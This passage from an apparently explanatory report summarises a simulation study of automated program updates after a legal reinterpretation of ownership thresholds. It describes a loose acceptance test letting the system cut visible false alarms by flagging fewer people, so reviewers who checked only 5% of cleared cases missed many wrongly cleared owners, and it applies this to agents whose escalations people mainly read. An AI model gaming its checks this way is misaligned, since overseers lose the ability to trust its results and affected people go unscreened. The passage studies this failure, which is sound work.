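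A brief search of research papers turned up no study that compares these designs before and after a real change in the law. The closest is *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026), which simulates a credit-screening program that flags risky company owners for review. At first, the program flags certain kinds of people if they hold at least 25% of a company. Partway through, the regulator changes its interpretation. In one version, the program must then multiply stakes along a chain of companies. Someone who owns 50% of a firm that owns 40% of the borrower now has a 20% stake, which is too small to flag.

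Reviewers in the simulation check every case the program flags but only 5% of those it clears. Software then proposes changes to the program. In one arrangement, a change must reduce errors on past cases, relabelled under the new interpretation, and introduce errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases the program already got right. In the other, a change only has to reduce the errors reviewers have seen recently.

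The stricter test admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed changes, and none increased errors on separate cases. The looser test admitted 309 harmful changes. In 49 of 90 runs, the program ended up missing more than 10% of the owners it should have flagged. It had reduced false alarms by flagging fewer people, and reviewers rarely saw the people it wrongly cleared. A review loop can fail in the same way if people mainly read the cases an agent escalates.

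Akhtyamov also ran the stricter test with the old labels, and it rejected every proposed change, which supports the earlier warning about outdated tests. Even with the new labels, the stricter test blocked the correct repair in half of the runs for the most extreme change in how to calculate stakes.

The simulation used invented data and simple programs in place of people and language models, and the correct repair was always among the available options. It included a manual update for comparison, but Akhtyamov assumed that this would arrive without errors after 2,000 cases, so the results can't show whether a review loop would be faster than an engineer. The simulation didn't include prior approval of each case or outside audits.

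All the simulated changes also made the rule less strict. The old program therefore raised false alarms, which reviewers always saw. The fee disclosure makes a rule stricter, so an outdated agent would let through quotes that it should stop. With the simulation's level of review, people would see only one in 20 of those quotes.
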